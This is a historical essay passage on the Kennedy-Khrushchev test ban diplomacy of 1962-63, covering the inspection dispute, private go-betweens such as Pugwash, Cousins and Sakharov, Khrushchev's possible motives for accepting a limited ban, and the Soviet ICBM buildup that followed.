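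Three weeks after the London conference ended, the idea had reached Khrushchev, who offered in his letter of 28 September to accept two or three boxes. Kennedy discussed them in his reply ten days later. Most ideas from these meetings did not get that far. Brennan (1963), in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, describes trying to answer the Soviet complaint that inspectors would find targets for American missiles. He argued that if the Soviet missiles kept moving and the inspectors' reports took long enough to reach home, the missiles would be gone before anyone could hit them. Of the Soviet participants who heard this, only the physicist Lev Artsimovich clearly understood it, and he thought it clever but unimportant.

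Kennedy and Khrushchev soon gave conflicting accounts of where the black-box proposal came from. In October Kennedy credited it to two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney. In December Khrushchev described it as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy answered that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal, and that the Americans who signed it had spoken only for themselves. None of those Americans was a seismologist. Khrushchev had apparently taken the signatures of a few private citizens as a sign of American policy, perhaps because Soviet scientists seldom signed such proposals without permission.

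Western governments were interested but cautious. Macmillan told Parliament on 22 November that the boxes might reduce the number of unexplained tremors but could not replace verification, as Hansard (1962) records. The boxes were useful only for policing underground tests. The 1963 treaty allows those tests and does not include the boxes, which were the best-known idea to come out of Pugwash. The movement still listed its work on the test ban among its achievements in the Pugwash Newsletter (1976). A writer in the Pugwash Newsletter (1980) was more careful, describing the usual picture of Pugwash as one of reports "whose impact is difficult to measure".

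### Where Khrushchev got his number

On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that, with Cuba settled, the two governments could turn to "a far simpler question", nuclear testing. He offered to allow three automatic seismic stations, known as black boxes, on Soviet territory. He also accepted two or three on-site inspections a year, but only in earthquake regions. His government had rejected on-site inspection since November 1961.

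Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied on 28 December that he was encouraged, but he objected to confining inspectors to earthquake regions, because a tremor in a normally quiet area would be the most suspicious kind. He also said there had been a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told Vasily Kuznetsov that two to four inspections a year might be enough, but Dean said the only figure he had mentioned was eight to ten.

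Dean and Kuznetsov had talked in New York on 30 October, two days after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles, and again on 7 November. William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, gave the official American account of these talks at Geneva, in the U.S. State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*. According to Foster, Dean said on 30 October only that the United States had in mind "a small number" of inspections. The Soviet Union had offered three in 1960, so Kuznetsov could easily have taken this to mean about three. But on 7 November Dean said eight to ten, and a Soviet diplomat afterwards checked the figure with Dean's colleague, Alexander Akalovsky. If Kuznetsov had honestly misunderstood Dean in October, that conversation should have corrected the mistake.

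The American accounts also conflict. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, recalled that it was Kuznetsov who proposed two or three inspections, first in late October and then on 7 November, when he read aloud from a memorandum by Khrushchev. Foster told the conference that the text Kuznetsov read that day ruled out all inspection. Dean's description of the offer may explain the difference. He wrote that it was for inspections by invitation, and that the wording was too hedged for him to tell whether inspectors would have a right to make them. An American official could reasonably have counted that as no inspection.

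If Dean's memory was right, Khrushchev had settled on his number before Dean named any figure. In that case the misunderstanding can't have prompted the offer, though it may have helped Khrushchev persuade his colleagues to accept it. Some accounts also trace Khrushchev's belief to a conversation between Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov. Neither Dean nor Foster mentioned that conversation, and a scientist's remark would have been weak grounds for such a concession.

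Similar confusion had arisen before. On 15 August 1962 Dean, Wiesner and a colleague met Kuznetsov informally in Dean's hotel room. They reported that they were now sure there was "no misunderstanding of position in either direction", according to the U.S. State Department's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*. The next month Robert Kennedy's remark about a pause in underground tests led Moscow to expect a long pause, which Naftali and colleagues cite as an example of the dangers of a secret channel. Officials like informal talks because they can try out a number without committing their governments, but the talks leave no agreed record of what anyone said.

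### Ten meetings in January

Khrushchev answered on 7 January that he still thought inspection unnecessary and had allowed two or three visits only to reach agreement. But he agreed to move two of his black boxes to suit the Americans. American and Soviet negotiators then held ten private meetings in New York and Washington between 14 and 31 January, and British diplomats joined them after the fourth meeting.

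They made some progress on instruments. The Soviet side handed over a list of 73 seismic stations, and the two sides exchanged data on background noise at possible sites for the boxes. James Goodby, an American official whose recollections are in ADST's interview collection, took a National Geographic map to the Soviet mission and marked where the Americans wanted boxes.

The scientists and private go-betweens made no difference on inspections. The Americans wanted to settle what inspectors could do before discussing how many visits they could make. Goodby thought the Americans might have accepted as few as five visits if the Soviets had given inspectors enough freedom. The Soviets would not discuss anything else until the Americans accepted three.

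The two sides also had different ideas of what the number of inspections meant. The Americans treated it as a sample of the unidentified tremors, while Khrushchev saw it as a political concession that he had already made. Under their earlier formula, the Americans had asked for one inspection for every five unidentified tremors, or 12 for 60 tremors and 20 for 100. In January Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, complained that they were still tying inspections to tremors, and that a lower figure therefore did not change the essence of their position.

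Dean had another objection to a quota of two or three. He had told Kuznetsov that the United States would always want to keep an inspection in reserve, so it could really use only one. This seems a fair point about a quota of two, but a weaker one about the difference between three and five.

Fedorenko ended the talks on 31 January. The U.S. Department of State records that American analysts thought Moscow still wanted a treaty and was moving the argument to Geneva so that neutral governments would press Washington to give way. The Americans were not well prepared. In *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, Wiesner warned that they had no clear position on many questions apart from the number of inspections. Washington later lowered its demand to seven and considered five or six. By then, in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner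 saw a "complete impasse" and no evidence that the Soviets would accept even that.

A comprehensive ban would probably have failed even without the confusion over Dean, since Goodby and most of his colleagues doubted that the Senate would ratify a treaty with only three inspections. But the confusion made Khrushchev angrier. He had persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept inspectors because he believed this would satisfy the Americans, who then asked for more. Burr and Montford quote him telling the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favored inspection were government employees trying to "introduce spies into USSR". Pugwash depended on the belief that scientists could speak independently of their governments, which Khrushchev evidently no longer held, at least about Western scientists who wanted inspections.

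### Norman Cousins and the two leaders

Kennedy tried to repair the damage through Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review* and a founder of the protest group SANE. In 2016 the historian Allen Pietrobon made the fullest case for Cousins's importance, in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough*. "Track II diplomacy" is contact between countries through private citizens.

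Cousins first went to Moscow in December 1962. Pope John XXIII had asked him to discuss relations between the Vatican and the Kremlin, and Kennedy asked him to add that Washington wanted peaceful relations and a test ban. Khrushchev saw him alone for more than three hours and said he wanted to meet Kennedy "more than halfway". Five days later Khrushchev sent the letter accepting inspections.

Wittner, in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, presents these events as cause and effect. The timing lends this some support, but much of the letter concerned what Dean and Kuznetsov had discussed weeks before Cousins arrived. By Dean's account, Kuznetsov was already offering two or three inspections on 7 November. Cousins may have prompted Khrushchev to write when he did, but probably did not give him the idea. Wittner also wrongly calls the letter the first direct communication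 between the leaders since the crisis; they had exchanged letters in November about the Soviet bombers in Cuba.

Cousins's second visit to Khrushchev is more likely to have mattered. On 12 March 1963 Kennedy spent 80 minutes with Cousins and asked him to assure Khrushchev that he genuinely wanted a treaty. In April, at his country retreat, Khrushchev complained bitterly to Cousins about the inspections. After six hours he agreed to accept Kennedy's explanation that there had been "an honest misunderstanding", but said that the next move was up to Kennedy.

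Khrushchev did not change his policy on testing that month. The visit had more effect in Washington, because Cousins came home convinced that Kennedy had to make a public gesture. On 30 April he proposed that the president give "the most important single speech" of his term. Kennedy liked the idea, and Theodore Sorensen drew on a draft by Cousins when he wrote the American University speech of 10 June. American University's *Norman Cousins* describes Sorensen as the writer, with help from a small group. But Schlesinger thought that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech on its own.

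This part of the story also has the best evidence. Wittner takes Khrushchev's words from the memoir that Cousins published in 1972, and no other American was in the room in December to confirm them. The message of 30 April, by contrast, survives in Sorensen's papers. Pietrobon adds new documents and secret White House recordings, and calls Cousins's role important and overlooked, though in some respects small. On this evidence, Cousins influenced Kennedy more than he did Khrushchev.

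Kennedy was open to advice that bypassed his own diplomats. Goodby recalled that when he wanted the president to hear an idea, he took it to the British embassy, which passed it to Macmillan, who raised it with Kennedy. This "worked like a charm for about three years", he said. Officials tend to remember their own ideas as the ones that mattered, and Goodby's memory was not perfect. In interviews that began in 1990, he said that the comprehensive draft of August 1962 had relied on black boxes, but the Pugwash scientists did not propose them until September, and Dean wrote that he still had no instructions about automatic stations in November.

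### Advice from the Soviet weapons laboratory

The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov had a more direct interest in the three-environment ban. He had helped design his country's hydrogen bombs and had become convinced that testing them in the open air killed people. In the late 1950s he calculated that even a "clean" one-megaton bomb would cause 6,600 deaths worldwide over 8,000 years.

Sakharov had access to Khrushchev but little influence over him. In July 1961 he handed Khrushchev a note objecting to the end of the test moratorium, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other scientists for half an hour or more. Two Soviet laboratories later built nearly identical bombs, and in September 1962 Sakharov tried to stop the second test as pointless, even telephoning Khrushchev. The minister in charge, Yefim Slavsky, secretly brought the test forward by several hours to keep him from interfering,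 and the bomb went off on 27 September. Sakharov later said he wept and decided to devote himself to ending tests that harmed living things. On 28 September Khrushchev sent Kennedy his letter offering to ban such tests.

Viktor Adamsky, a junior colleague of Sakharov's, suggested to him that a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater could break the deadlock. Adamsky set out the idea in a memorandum to Khrushchev, and Sakharov used his connections to get it to the leadership quickly. Sakharov later explained that such a ban stopped the radioactive contamination and needed no inspectors.

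Some accounts date the proposal to 1962, possibly before the crisis. But sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, an online history of Sakharov's life, dates the memorandum to the spring of 1963. That would place it after the inspection talks failed and shortly before Khrushchev's speech of 2 July, when it would have been most useful to him.

Writers differ on how much it achieved. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov "finally succeeded in convincing" the Soviet leaders to accept a limited ban. An American scientist who worked on test ban policy, writing in *Sakharov and the Nuclear Test Ban* (2018), calls Sakharov's role "major, perhaps crucial", but adds that the Americans did not know who he was at the time. According to its published summary, Adamsky's article, *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, is about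 how he and his colleagues "attempted" to influence policy. Sakharov said only that he was proud of his contribution.

The more modest versions are easier to believe. Both sides had already proposed a three-environment ban, so Khrushchev did not need Adamsky to tell him about one. He still had to accept that underground tests would continue. A bomb designer's opinion could have carried weight on that question, since the designers would have to test their weapons underground. But these accounts include no record of Khrushchev or his colleagues discussing the memorandum, and Khrushchev had twice in two years ignored Sakharov's advice on testing.

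### What the go-betweens owed to the crisis

Most of these contacts would have existed without the missile crisis. The Pugwash scientists proposed black boxes more than a month before the U-2 photographed the missiles, and Sakharov made his vow in September. Cousins had been organizing private Soviet-American conferences since his visit to the Soviet Union in 1960, and one was just beginning when the crisis broke out. But he became Kennedy's messenger only after the crisis. In an interview summarized by GBH, a Boston broadcaster, he remembered the crisis as a turning point that gave both leaders a "blazing awareness" of what nuclear war would mean.

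The crisis probably had more effect on Khrushchev's position on inspection. In September he had offered black boxes but no inspectors. By 19 December, and perhaps by 7 November, he was willing to accept two or three inspections a year, and he himself linked the new effort to the end of the crisis. This supports the catalyst account, but the support is limited because he had already offered three in 1960, and if he believed that the Americans had since come down to that number, he may have thought he was closing a deal.

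The offer also concerned a comprehensive ban. Goodby recalled that American officials were sounding out senators, apparently about a limited treaty, when news of the Soviet offer interrupted them. If he remembered correctly, the crisis at first made the three-environment ban less likely, because it encouraged both governments to spend another winter negotiating a comprehensive ban, on which they could not agree.

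## Why Khrushchev accepted a three-environment ban in July 1963

In September 1962 Khrushchev told Kennedy that he could not accept a ban that left the Americans free to test underground, but ten months later he proposed one himself. The Americans and British had been offering a three-environment ban since August 1962 and were only waiting for him to agree, so any explanation of the treaty has to account for his change of mind.

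Khrushchev changed his position in two ways that summer. He withdrew his December offer of two or three inspections, which ended any chance of a comprehensive ban. He also stopped asking for a moratorium on underground tests, which removed the main obstacle to a limited ban. His reason for refusing inspections may not explain why he accepted continued American testing underground.

### Deadlock in the spring

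On 6 March Khrushchev told the British ambassador, Humphrey Trevelyan, that he would not add a single inspection to his offer. Burr and Montford suggest that Khrushchev may have been especially worried about spies because the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky a few months earlier. Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, had given the Americans and the British important information about the Soviet strategic position.

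In a joint letter to Khrushchev on 15 April, Kennedy and Macmillan argued that the gap between three inspections and seven "should not be impossible to resolve" (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet*, 1963). They mentioned the neutral governments' idea of a single quota of inspections covering several years, which would be more flexible than an annual number. They thought that neither side would make a concession without a finished treaty in sight, so they offered to send very senior representatives to Moscow, and to meet Khrushchev themselves if those representatives came close to agreement.

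The letter did not propose leaving out underground tests. The two ambassadors had to wait until 24 April to deliver it. Khrushchev's first reaction was discouraging, according to The Press's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963), and the State Department said nobody at the meeting had discussed a specific number of inspections.

In his replies of May and June, Khrushchev agreed to receive the envoys, which committed him to very little, since he could see them without saying anything new about inspections. He was not especially conciliatory on other subjects either. Realtime1960s' *1960s Timeline* records that on 23 May he publicly warned the United States against blockading or attacking Cuba.

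### Kennedy's speech at American University

Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on 10 June in a commencement address at American University and said they would aim at a comprehensive test ban. He promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. He also asked Americans to reexamine their attitudes toward peace and the Soviet Union, and recalled how much the Soviet people had suffered in the Second World War.

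The speech pleased Khrushchev, who let the state-controlled Soviet press reprint it, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. *Izvestia* published the text on 12 June. Burr and Montford quote Khrushchev calling it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". They also describe a CIA report of 11 June whose source, a Soviet official at an international organization, thought the speech had improved the chances of a test ban. But the official also expected the two sides to settle the inspection dispute easily and the coming talks with China to go well, and so probably did not know Khrushchev's thinking well.

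The effect of Kennedy's speech is harder to judge. Khrushchev had agreed to the talks before Kennedy gave it, and he answered its call for a comprehensive treaty by offering a three-environment ban. On 15 July he told Harriman that the speech was wise and had taken great courage, but that he had seen no deeds to match it. He was bargaining, so he had a reason to sound unimpressed. The speech probably made a compromise easier for him to defend to his colleagues and to other communists, because he could point to an American president who had publicly supported peace.

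Western officials did not expect the compromise. On 14 June Rusk told colleagues that he had "no illusions" about the talks, which Kennedy thought might be the last chance of an understanding. On 20 June David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador in Washington, doubted that the Soviets would drop their demand for a comprehensive ban or nothing. Khrushchev dropped it twelve days later. Western diplomats' later explanations should be treated with caution because the motives they described had not led them to expect the change.

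Meanwhile, the Americans were preparing to test in the atmosphere again if they had to. The Office of the Historian's *June 1963*, a list of documents, includes decisions on preparing for such tests overseas and a 21 June message in which Kennedy told Macmillan about a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Published counts list no Soviet tests in 1963, so the event was probably something else. But neither side could be sure that the pause in atmospheric testing would last without a treaty.

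### The offer in East Berlin

On 2 July, while visiting East Berlin, Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances. He did not mention the underground moratorium he had insisted on the previous September.

Khrushchev presented the ban as an old Soviet proposal. On 15 July he told Harriman that a draft had been ready until the Western governments spoiled it by raising the problem of underground tests. This was misleading, because his own government had insisted on covering those tests. But it allowed him to give way on the moratorium without admitting it.

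### The meeting of 15 July

Khrushchev talked with Harriman and Hailsham in his Kremlin office for more than three hours, and Harriman sent Washington a 20-page account of the meeting. Khrushchev was in a good mood. He listed a test ban, a non-aggression pact, disarmament and a German peace treaty as subjects for agreement, and joked that they might settle all four before dinner.

Then, to save time, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and said he would not accept even one. He still preferred a comprehensive ban without inspectors and was willing to have black boxes. But a three-environment ban required no inspection, and he was ready to sign one if the Western governments were.

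Harriman assured Khrushchev that the United States did not intend to use inspections to spy. Khrushchev compared the promise to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping somebody in the room to watch the cat, but Khrushchev replied that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. He also rejected a British proposal for scientists from the two sides to discuss detection, since they would only exchange polite views.

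Harriman and Hailsham said that their governments preferred a comprehensive ban but would accept a limited one as a first step. This settled the kind of treaty they would sign. The Soviet draft named France as a party, and Hailsham pointed out that nobody present could speak for France. Khrushchev then agreed to remove the reference, but reserved the right to return to the question if France refused to join.

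Khrushchev argued harder for the non-aggression pact. Even so, Harriman reported that day that Khrushchev was clearly ready to go ahead without it, according to the U.S. Department of State. Gromyko soon tried to keep the pact under discussion. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department* records his remark that how optimistic the joint communiqués could be would depend on progress toward the pact.

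Khrushchev made modest claims for a test ban. He said it would neither stop the arms race nor rule out war, because both sides had already tested enough and could go on building up their forces and producing nuclear weapons. It would assure the public that there would be no more contamination of the atmosphere, which he called a big thing. He had a reason to play down the ban, since he was arguing for the pact, but he said something similar in public on 26 July, after the negotiators had finished. Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War* reports his warning that the treaty by itself "cannot avert the danger of war".

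### What each motive should have left behind

If a motive was important to Khrushchev's decision, it should show in when he acted, what he agreed to or what he said in private. The signs should differ depending on the motive.

| Motive | When he would have moved | What he would have wanted in a treaty | What he would have talked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding Soviet weakness | Whenever inspection came up | No foreign inspectors near missiles | Spies |
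| Saving money | While revising the economic plan | Lower military spending | Budgets and farming |
| The quarrel with China | As the quarrel worsened | Terms that many countries could accept quickly | Isolating Beijing |
| West German weapons | As NATO's nuclear fleet came closer | Limits on West Germany | The Multilateral Force |
| World opinion | When public alarm was high | An end to fallout | What the public wanted |
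| Rivals at home | When a rival gained or lost power | Terms that hard-liners could accept | Pressure from colleagues or generals |
| Fear of war after Cuba | Soon after October 1962 | Protection against accident or surprise | The crisis |

### Spies and missile bases

Khrushchev complained about spies to nearly every Westerner who raised inspection with him. Those complaints are consistent with the explanation in his memoirs that inspectors would have found out how weak his country was. Another proposal he made on 15 July suggests which secrets he wanted to protect. To guard against surprise attack, he offered to let Western inspectors watch railway junctions, airfields, ports and major roads in agreed zones if Soviet inspectors could do the same on Western territory. When Harriman asked whether this would include missile bases, Khrushchev said no, arguing that missiles and their launching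 pads did not move and so could not be massed for an attack.

So Khrushchev objected to inspectors who might travel around the Soviet Union looking for test sites and see how few missiles there were, not to every foreign inspector on principle. The offer is imperfect evidence, because he may have expected the West to turn it down and the zones could have covered very little Soviet territory, but it fits the other evidence well.

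Khrushchev's fear of spies had limits, since he had offered two or three inspections in December 1962. His secrecy and his anger over the misunderstanding about that number together explain fairly well why there was no comprehensive ban. They do not explain why he dropped his demand for a moratorium on underground tests, because he had been just as secretive in September 1962, when he was still demanding one.

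### Fertilizer and the military budget

Khrushchev talked at length about fertilizer at the 15 July meeting because he had finished his report on the subject two days earlier. He said that American farmers used 227 kilograms per hectare and Soviet farmers only 70. He planned to close the gap in five or six years by investing 5.8 billion rubles, and then to put about 10 billion more into plastics and artificial fibers. The total was close to the CIA's estimate of 15 billion rubles for the program.

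Khrushchev also said that the Soviet Union had enough missiles and would spend less on them. That same day, his military had suggested spending the savings on other weapons. He thought that generals would always ask for more unless someone restrained them.

This is unusually good evidence of an economic motive, because it comes from Khrushchev himself, from the days when he was deciding. But he told Harriman that he would cut spending on missiles with or without an agreement, so by his own account he did not need a treaty to do so. The test ban would save little money anyway, since underground tests cost more than open-air tests. He did propose freezing military budgets at their 1963 levels, which could have saved a great deal, but said he did not want to discuss it then. The economy therefore explains why he wanted calmer relations with the West better than it explains why he signed this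 treaty.

Some accounts also mention the failure of Soviet farming. Khrushchev's interest in fertilizer shows that he was worried about crop yields, but the disastrous harvest of 1963 came too late to affect his decision. In July, a few months before the Soviet Union was buying wheat from North America, he told Harriman that it might one day offer grain to the United States.

### What Khrushchev did about China that month

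The quarrel with China fits the timing well, and some evidence for this explanation does not depend on Harriman's theory. Selvage's *Poland and the Sino-Soviet Rift, 1963-1965*, which uses Polish archives, says that Khrushchev scheduled the test ban talks for mid-July, when a Chinese delegation would be in Moscow. It also describes his proposal that same month to admit Mongolia, which lies between the Soviet Union and China, to the Warsaw Pact.

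Poland's foreign ministry saw almost no military value in the idea and expected both China and the West to see it as directed against Beijing. Poland and other allies objected, and Khrushchev dropped it at a Warsaw Pact meeting on 26 and 27 July, just after the negotiators initialed the test ban. He probably would not have made the proposal if he had still hoped to repair the alliance with China. The following January he told Gomułka that there was no turning back, and that he would order a nuclear strike if Chinese troops crossed the border.

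This is good evidence that by July Khrushchev no longer minded offending Beijing and may have wanted to, but it is only indirect evidence about the test ban. He said little about China to Harriman. When Harriman asked, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Beijing if he could get a visa. Later he admitted that the two parties disagreed about nuclear war, but said that his "Chinese friends" would surely come to understand the Soviet position.

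Khrushchev also joked that Harriman wanted to get him expelled from the party, since people could say that a capitalist supported his views. The joke suggests why he would not have told an American envoy about any plan to use the treaty against China, so his silence is weak evidence that he had no such plan.

### Germany, and the wish to be treated as an equal

If Khrushchev mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany, he had a good opportunity to say so on 15 July, when Harriman raised the spread of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev said only that the Soviet position was well known and that he was ready to negotiate on that basis. In Harriman's account, Khrushchev mentioned neither the Multilateral Force nor a West German bomb. He said he was not asking the West to recognize East Germany through the non-aggression pact, and he did not want to discuss a German peace treaty there.

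Two days later, however, his government raised the subject in a memorandum to China, which Selvage quotes as promising that the Soviet position on the spread of nuclear weapons left no "backdoor" through which NATO could distribute them. By October, Soviet officials were prepared to leave NATO that option. So the German danger seems to have mattered more in what Moscow told other communists than in what Khrushchev asked of the Americans.

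The desire for equal standing with the United States, which Radchenko emphasizes, is easier to find in what Khrushchev said. The United States was far ahead in nuclear strength, but on 15 July Khrushchev told Harriman that the two countries were more or less equal. He also said that he did not want to buy anything from the United States but wanted it to repeal a trade law that discriminated against his country.

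But he had wanted recognition for years. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko 2018) attributes the resumption of testing in 1961 partly to his need to recover prestige after building the Berlin Wall, and identifies a demand for equal treatment as a motive for placing missiles in Cuba. If the same wish led him to set off the largest bomb in history in 1961 and to sign a test ban in 1963, something else must explain why he changed course.

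### World opinion and rivals at home

Khrushchev told Harriman that a test ban would satisfy public opinion about fallout. That gave him a reason to prefer a limited ban to no treaty, but he had already resisted that reason for nearly a year.

The best evidence that rivals influenced Khrushchev is the timing of Frol Kozlov's stroke. Kozlov, whom many Western observers regarded as Khrushchev's likely successor and as more hard-line, had the stroke in April 1963 and never returned to work. If Kozlov had been preventing a compromise, Khrushchev should have become more flexible afterwards. Khrushchev did become more flexible about underground testing, but he also withdrew his offer of inspections, the concession a hard-liner would have disliked most. One would expect that if he was still protecting himself from critics, so Kozlov's illness does little to explain the treaty.

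His temperament may explain why he changed his mind so suddenly. Weil, citing William Taubman's biography, notes Khrushchev's habit of looking for dramatic but simple solutions. He had so much power that he could drop a demand almost as soon as he tired of it. But he was just as impulsive in the years when he refused a limited ban.

### Fear of war after Cuba

Khrushchev was afraid of nuclear war. Craig and Radchenko, drawing on Taubman's biography and on Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali's history of Khrushchev's foreign policy, trace this fear to the mid-1950s. In 1954 the physicist Igor Kurchatov sent him an article warning that a large nuclear war would annihilate the countries that fought it. Khrushchev later recalled that he "couldn't sleep for several days" after learning about the weapons, until he became convinced that nobody could ever use them. Soviet leaders had previously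 talked about the death of capitalism, but after the Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, they began to talk among themselves about a war that would kill everyone.

The records of the Presidium, the small group that ran the Soviet Communist Party, show that this fear influenced his ideas about arms control before the missile crisis. On 1 February 1960 he told his colleagues that the Soviet Union should offer to destroy all its missiles and that the offer would be "completely sincere", but he also talked about keeping some weapons as a deterrent. On 25 October 1962, during the crisis, he told the Presidium that fighting was not in their interest and that the future depended on the Soviet Union, not on Cuba. Five days later he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that he had been horrified when Fidel Castro proposed striking the United States first, and that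 Castro clearly had no idea what thermonuclear war was.

These records are good evidence that the crisis frightened Khrushchev, but they also show that he knew what a nuclear war would mean and had thought about disarmament before the crisis. Craig and Radchenko argue that fear of nuclear war makes leaders step back when war seems close, but leaves them free to bluster and build weapons at other times. If they are right, the fear explains Khrushchev's retreat on 28 October 1962 much better than his decision the following July, when no war was imminent.

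The July meeting shows only faint signs of the crisis. Khrushchev began by saying that nuclear war would destroy aggressors and victims alike, and his inspectors at railway junctions and airfields were meant to prevent surprise attack. But when Harriman described the hotline as a small but important step, Khrushchev agreed that it was not a big one. In Harriman's account, Khrushchev never mentioned Cuba. He may have been avoiding a humiliating subject, so his silence should not count for much.

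The timing is a greater difficulty for the view that fear from the crisis led Khrushchev to accept the ban. He offered inspections in the winter, when that fear was freshest, and withdrew the offer in July.

### How strong the evidence is for each motive

Khrushchev's refusal of inspectors is the easiest part of his decision to explain. He repeatedly told British and American visitors that he wanted to protect Soviet secrecy, and he gave the same reason in his memoirs. The inspection misunderstanding also made him less willing to compromise.

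The evidence about why Khrushchev dropped the moratorium is weaker. The simplest explanation is the one he gave Harriman on 15 July, that both sides would only repeat the same arguments about underground tests, so they should sign a treaty where they had no differences. In September 1962 he could still hope for a comprehensive ban on his own terms, or at least a long pause in underground tests. By the summer of 1963 the Americans had refused both, and insisting on the moratorium would have left him with no treaty. This explains why he had to choose between the moratorium and a treaty, but he could still have gone without a treaty, as he had for months.

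Of Khrushchev's possible reasons for wanting a treaty by then, the quarrel with China has the best evidence. It worsened at the right time, and the Polish records show him acting against Beijing in the same weeks. But the claim that he wanted the test ban to isolate China is still an inference, first drawn by Harriman. His wish to move money out of weapons is almost as well supported. He talked about it at length, and the CIA noticed it independently, but he could have cut military spending without a test ban.

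World opinion is the next most important reason. Khrushchev said the treaty would satisfy it, but it does not explain why he acted in 1963. Fear of war after Cuba ranks below these three as a reason for dropping the moratorium. The fear is clear in the Soviet records from October 1962, but they do not link it to what he did in July. It may have mattered more as a reason to stop threatening the West, which made any negotiation easier. The wish to be treated as an equal was probably always present, so it does little to explain the timing.

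The evidence is weakest for the explanations based on Germany and on Khrushchev's rivals at home. The German explanation rests mostly on historians' interpretations of the wider settlement in Europe, and on 15 July Khrushchev passed up a direct invitation to pursue the German issue. The explanation based on rivals depends on Kozlov's stroke and on the assumption that Khrushchev had wanted to drop the moratorium before April but could not.

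## The Soviet missile buildup: did the crisis teach restraint?

In July 1963 Khrushchev told Harriman that the Soviet Union had enough missiles and would spend less on them. Seven years later it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. This buildup is hard to reconcile with Schlesinger's claim that the crisis left both leaders determined to bring the arms race under control.

### How many missiles each side had

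An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can reach one superpower from the other's territory. The figures below count launchers at the end of each year. They come from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, a 1990 compilation for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

| Year | American ICBM launchers | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|
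| 1962 | 203 | 30 |
| 1963 | 597 | 80 |
| 1964 | 907 | 180 |
| 1965 | 854 | 225 |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 333 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 701 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 909 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,361 |

The American figures come largely from Air Force and Pentagon records. The Soviet figures are less certain because most of them come from American intelligence, which tended to overestimate in the early years. An estimate published by the U.S. Department of State gave 205 to 235 Soviet launchers in mid-1964 and 250 to 350 in mid-1965. Norris and Cochran's later count for 1965 is at the very bottom of the estimate for that year, even after subtracting the 20 to 25 test-site launchers that they leave out.

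The table's figure for 1970 can be checked against Soviet documents. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a former Soviet official, which list 1,254 ICBMs that year, excluding older types. Norris and Cochran (1997) count 220 of those older missiles in 1965 and say that the Soviet Union began to retire them only in 1971. The total is therefore about 1,470, roughly 110 more than the table shows. The counts may come from different times of year or use different definitions of when a silo was ready. On either count, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBMs in about 1969 or 1970. It was still well behind in total strategic warheads in 1970, with about 2,200 to the Americans' 5,200, because the United States had many more weapons on bombers and submarines.

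In the two years after the crisis, the United States added about 700 ICBMs and the Soviet Union 150. So the Americans were arming much faster than the Soviets while the two governments were negotiating the 1963 agreements. The first Minuteman, the missile that would make up most of the American force, had gone on alert during the crisis, on 27 October 1962. Soviet growth was steepest after 1966, under Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev in October 1964.

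### Kuznetsov's remark

Writers who trace the Soviet buildup to Cuba often quote Vasily Kuznetsov's warning that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. They usually say he gave the warning to John McCloy, who represented Kennedy in the New York talks on removing the missiles. Schlesinger repeated the remark 24 years later, describing a conversation between other people.

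Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected to the United States, heard Kuznetsov say something similar. In *Breaking with Moscow*, the extract from his memoir printed in Time, Shevchenko recalls the usually calm Kuznetsov saying with emotion that Moscow would "never tolerate such humiliation as we suffered in the missile crisis", but does not say when. He adds that whenever anyone opposed spending more on strategic weapons, somebody was sure to ask, "Remember Cuba?"

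Kuznetsov may have been blustering when he spoke to an American, so what he said in front of Soviet colleagues is better evidence of what he thought. Shevchenko also wrote his account about two decades later, for Western readers, but the two stories are similar enough that Kuznetsov probably did say something like this. The remark shows how humiliated Soviet officials felt, but it is weaker evidence about why the Soviet Union built so many missiles, because Kuznetsov was a diplomat and did not run the missile program. In the same weeks, according to Arthur Dean, Kuznetsov was also offering the Americans two or three inspections a year for a test ban.

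Shevchenko says the generals had never liked the Cuban plan because they wanted a long program to match and eventually overtake the United States, not a quick substitute. Khrushchev had resisted because the program would take money from consumer goods. After the crisis, "military arguments prevailed". If Shevchenko is right, the crisis helped the generals get a buildup they already wanted.

### When Soviet leaders chose the missiles

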